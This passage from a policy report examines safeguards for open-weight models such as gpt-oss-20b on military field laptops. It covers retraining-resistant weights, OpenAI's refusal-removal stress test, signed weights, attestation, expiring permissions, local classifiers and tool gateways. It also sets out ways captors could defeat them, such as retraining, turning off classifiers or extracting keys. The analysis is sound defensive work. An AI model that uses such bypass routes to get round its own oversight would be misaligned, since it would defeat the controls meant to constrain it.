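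Rosati and colleagues tried to slow down all retraining, harmful or not. Their method relies on how sharply the loss curves as a weight changes. In the simplest case, with one weight w, curvature L and learning rate η, each training step gives:

new w = (1 − ηL) × old w

With curvature L = 1 and learning rate η = 0.1, the weight moves 10 percent closer to its best value at each step. If L is 10,000 times larger, the same learning rate multiplies the weight's distance from that value by −999 at each step, and training diverges. A far smaller learning rate would be stable, but the changes to the weight can be too small to have any effect. Rosati and colleagues increase the curvature in a few layers and cancel the effect on the model's output. In their tests, which included gpt-oss-20b, training broke down once the increase was large enough.

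They also proved that an attacker who knows their method can restore normal training by making the model larger. The resources this takes rise in proportion to the model's size. They recommend the method for preventing accidental misuse and don't claim that it stops a determined opponent.

The method is poorly suited to a field laptop because the unit couldn't train its own adapter either. Most laptops also depend on simple quantisation, which, according to Rosati and colleagues, destroys the model because the altered weights cover such a wide range of values.

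### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that can't stop people from altering a model can find out beforehand what the altered model could do. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, as Wallace and colleagues describe. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with a little tuning the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA. When EdgeRunner AI removed refusals from its own model, the model's scores on military tests fell. The team's result suggests that a well-equipped attacker may be able to avoid that loss.

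For biology, Wallace and colleagues trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory procedures with errors for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises. They compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed o3. For the biology comparison, they used a version of o3 without refusals.

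They chose o3 because OpenAI had already judged it to be below "High", the risk level that would have counted against release. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. It scored below o3 on all the cybersecurity tests, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI concluded from these results that the altered model stayed below High.

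The altered gpt-oss was generally stronger in biology than the other open-weight models, by small margins. The team hadn't retrained those models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. But Wallace and colleagues list reasons they may have underestimated its full ability, including limited training data and simple tools. They didn't try to restore the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out.

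They also warn against judging each new model only by the danger it adds, because a series of small, acceptable increases can end at an unacceptable level. The open-weight models in their comparison date from 2025, and by September 2026 GLM-5.3 was far more capable in cybersecurity. Passing the 2025 test is therefore weak evidence about any later model.

The study has two gaps for a military buyer. It does not test the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which is the one that fits on a laptop, and it does not cover targeting or the law of armed conflict. A contractor could run a cheaper version of the study before handing over a model. Its staff would train the finished model as someone who captured a laptop might, then see what it could do and how much of the unit's training text it revealed. The results would help decide which training data to leave out and which posts should get the model, but the test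 would offer no further protection once the laptops were sent out.

### Proving which model is running

The remaining safeguards are on the machine itself. Headquarters signs each model file's hash with a private key that it keeps. The laptop can check the signature offline because it needs only the matching public key, and it refuses to load a file that fails the check.

Someone who controls the laptop could replace the program that does the checking. Attestation deals with this by giving the job to a separate security chip. As the laptop starts, each program reports the next one to the chip before running it, and the chip updates a record:

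new record = H(old record, hash of the next program)

H is a hash function. Software can add to the record but can't rewrite it without restarting the machine, so a change to any program produces a different final value. If the last program also adds the hash of the model's weights to the record, the record covers the model too.

A nearby computer can then request proof by sending the chip a random number, which the chip signs together with the record. Because the number is new each time, an old reply won't work. Headquarters can't request proof while the link is down, but a vehicle's own computer could require it before accepting a command from the laptop. The chip can also keep the key to the encrypted disk and release it only if the record matches the approved value, which requires no other machine.

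Many ordinary business laptops have such a chip, and disk encryption programs use it. Extending the record to a language model's weights on a field laptop appears to be only a proposal so far.

A poisoned model with a valid signature would pass attestation, just as it would pass a hash check. Attestation also can't keep gpt-oss-20b from an enemy, who can download a copy. It can protect the unit's adapter and documents, and the laptop's authorization to send commands to a vehicle. An enemy who captures the laptop may still extract the keys from its hardware, given a laboratory and enough time.

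The same check would reject an adapter the unit trained last night. Headquarters could solve this by giving the unit its own signing key, with a certificate that limits the key to one base model and low-risk tasks. The force should also hold the master key itself. If the supplier held it, the supplier could refuse to sign the next version, giving it close to the power over military work that the Pentagon feared Anthropic would have.

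### Permissions that expire

An expiring permission is a small signed file containing the model's hash, the laptop's identity, the permitted tasks and an end date. A new one might take 200 bytes. A radio that sends 1,200 bits a second could deliver it in under two seconds, so a unit needs little contact to keep its model running.

The laptop also needs a clock that its user can't set back. It could use satellite time, but an enemy can jam or fake the signal. Alternatively, a security chip can keep a counter that only goes up, and the permission could allow a set number of model calls instead of days. On the EdgeRunner estimates, a unit makes about 400 calls a day, so 2,800 calls would last a week. But a busy unit would run out sooner, probably during combat.

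The length of the permission decides who bears the risk. Suppose that links fail for random periods averaging m days, and that the unit renewed its permission for T days just before the link failed. Then:

chance that the permission expires before the link returns = e^(−T/m)

If the average failure lasts three days, a three-day permission expires too early in 37 percent of cases and a seven-day one in 10 percent. A 30-day permission almost never expires too early, but a captor could then use the laptop for up to a month. The formula assumes that failures are random, so it doesn't cover deliberate jamming.

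Commercial software licences have long used expiry dates, and the Pentagon's counter-drone memo allows time-limited approvals on paper. Combining the two in an expiring permission that a chip enforces on a field model seems to be another proposal.

### A classifier on the same machine

A supplier's classifiers stay in its data centre, but a unit can run its own, such as gpt-oss-safeguard. The local program would send each question to the classifier, run the main model if the question passed, and check the answer before showing it or acting on it.

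The classifier needs memory and time. One as large as gpt-oss-20b would take another 13.7 GB, so the two models would fill 27.4 GB of a 32 GB gaming card and wouldn't fit on a 16 GB laptop. A classifier with 1 billion weights would fit easily, but would probably misjudge more cases.

If a classifier wrongly blocks 1 percent of a unit's 400 daily calls, the unit loses four calls a day, and a single blocked call can stop an agent halfway through a task. False alarms are harder to avoid with military text, as EdgeRunner AI found when its judge models mistook full answers for refusals. A force would have to test its classifier on its own lawful questions before relying on it.

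A classifier can catch a careless request or a hostile instruction hidden in a captured document. It offers little protection against someone who controls the software and can turn the classifier off, unless the security chip keeps the model locked without it.

### Limits on what a model can reach

A model can affect the world only through the people who read its answers and the tools connected to it. The most reliable way to keep it from firing a weapon is not to connect it to one. A model that helps mechanics needs to read manuals, but it doesn't need a radio, access to a vehicle's controls or permission to delete files.

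If an agent does need tools, a gateway can sit between them and the model. The gateway is an ordinary program with fixed rules. Suppose an agent that directs supply vehicles writes an order to send one to a grid reference. The gateway checks that the command is on its list, that the vehicle belongs to the unit and that the destination is inside the permitted area. It might also require an officer to press a button. It passes on the order only if these requirements are met. The checks don't depend on why the model wrote the command, so they work just as well if fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals.

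Testers can check a gateway more thoroughly than a language model, because a gateway might accept 20 commands, each with a few values in fixed ranges, whereas nobody can list everything a soldier might type into the model. Vendors' accounts suggest that some limits of this kind already exist in Legion Intelligence's disconnected device and in the autopilots of the vehicles that Scout AI's Fury directs.

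A gateway can permit several moves that together amount to an ambush nobody approved. Its list of protected buildings goes out of date while the unit is offline, so it may not show that a school became a hospital the day before. The gateway also does nothing about advice. If a model recommends the wrong target and an officer believes it, the officer's order reaches the gun crew without passing through any software.

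| Control on the device | What exists | What it needs when disconnected | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed weights | Standard technique for software; proposal for field models | A public key stored on the laptop | Show that the approved model is safe |
| Attestation | Chips in ordinary laptops; proposal for model weights | The chip, and a nearby computer to ask for proof | Keep a public base model from an enemy |
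| Expiring permission | Commercial licences and a Pentagon memo; proposal for field models | A protected clock or counter | Tell a captor from a unit cut off by jamming |
| Local classifier | Downloadable models, such as gpt-oss-safeguard | Memory, time and a written policy | Stop someone who can turn it off |
| Tool limits | Vendors' claims, such as Legion's; limits in vehicle autopilots | Current maps and lists | Control what people do with advice |

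### When the owner and the captor hold the same laptop

Armies choose open weights so that they can change a model without asking anyone. A safeguard that resists alteration takes away some of that freedom, because a soldier and an enemy who has captured the device would retrain the model in the same way. Telling them apart requires something outside the weights, such as a key, which the enemy may also have captured.

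Designers also have to decide what happens when a check fails because the permission has expired, the chip is damaged or the record doesn't match. A control that fails closed stops the model, which keeps a captor from using it but may also take it away from a unit whose laptop was damaged by a blast. A control that fails open lets the model keep running, so the unit can still use it, but an enemy can get past the control by breaking it.

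Whether to fail open or fail closed can differ for each function. If the model can no longer steer a vehicle, the crew can drive it by hand, so failing closed does little harm as long as the vehicle has a driver's seat and someone still trained to drive it. A drone that loses its model in flight needs a safe fallback, such as landing or returning. Looking up a tourniquet procedure can fail open, since the manual contains little secret information and a medic may need it at once.

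An emergency override would help a unit in trouble. It might unlock the model for a few hours after two officers entered separate codes, and leave a record of its use. But it would fail if one of the officers had been killed, and a captor could force prisoners to use it.

Limits in the weights and limits on tools also protect against different people. An enemy who copies the weights to his own computer leaves behind the gateway, the classifier and the expiry date. Only the developer's changes to the weights still restrict him, and further training undid most of the defences tested in 2026. Gaps in the model's knowledge lasted longest in the original experiments, but an enemy can supply the missing information in a prompt.

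Limits on tools do more against mistakes, hijacked agents and soldiers in a hurry, which are daily problems for any unit that uses a model. However, researchers have attacked protected weights hundreds of times and published the results, while this report's case for gateways rests on their design and on vendors' claims. A force could narrow this gap in evidence by giving testers an agent that never refuses, connecting it to the real gateway with the weapons removed, and counting the forbidden commands that get through.
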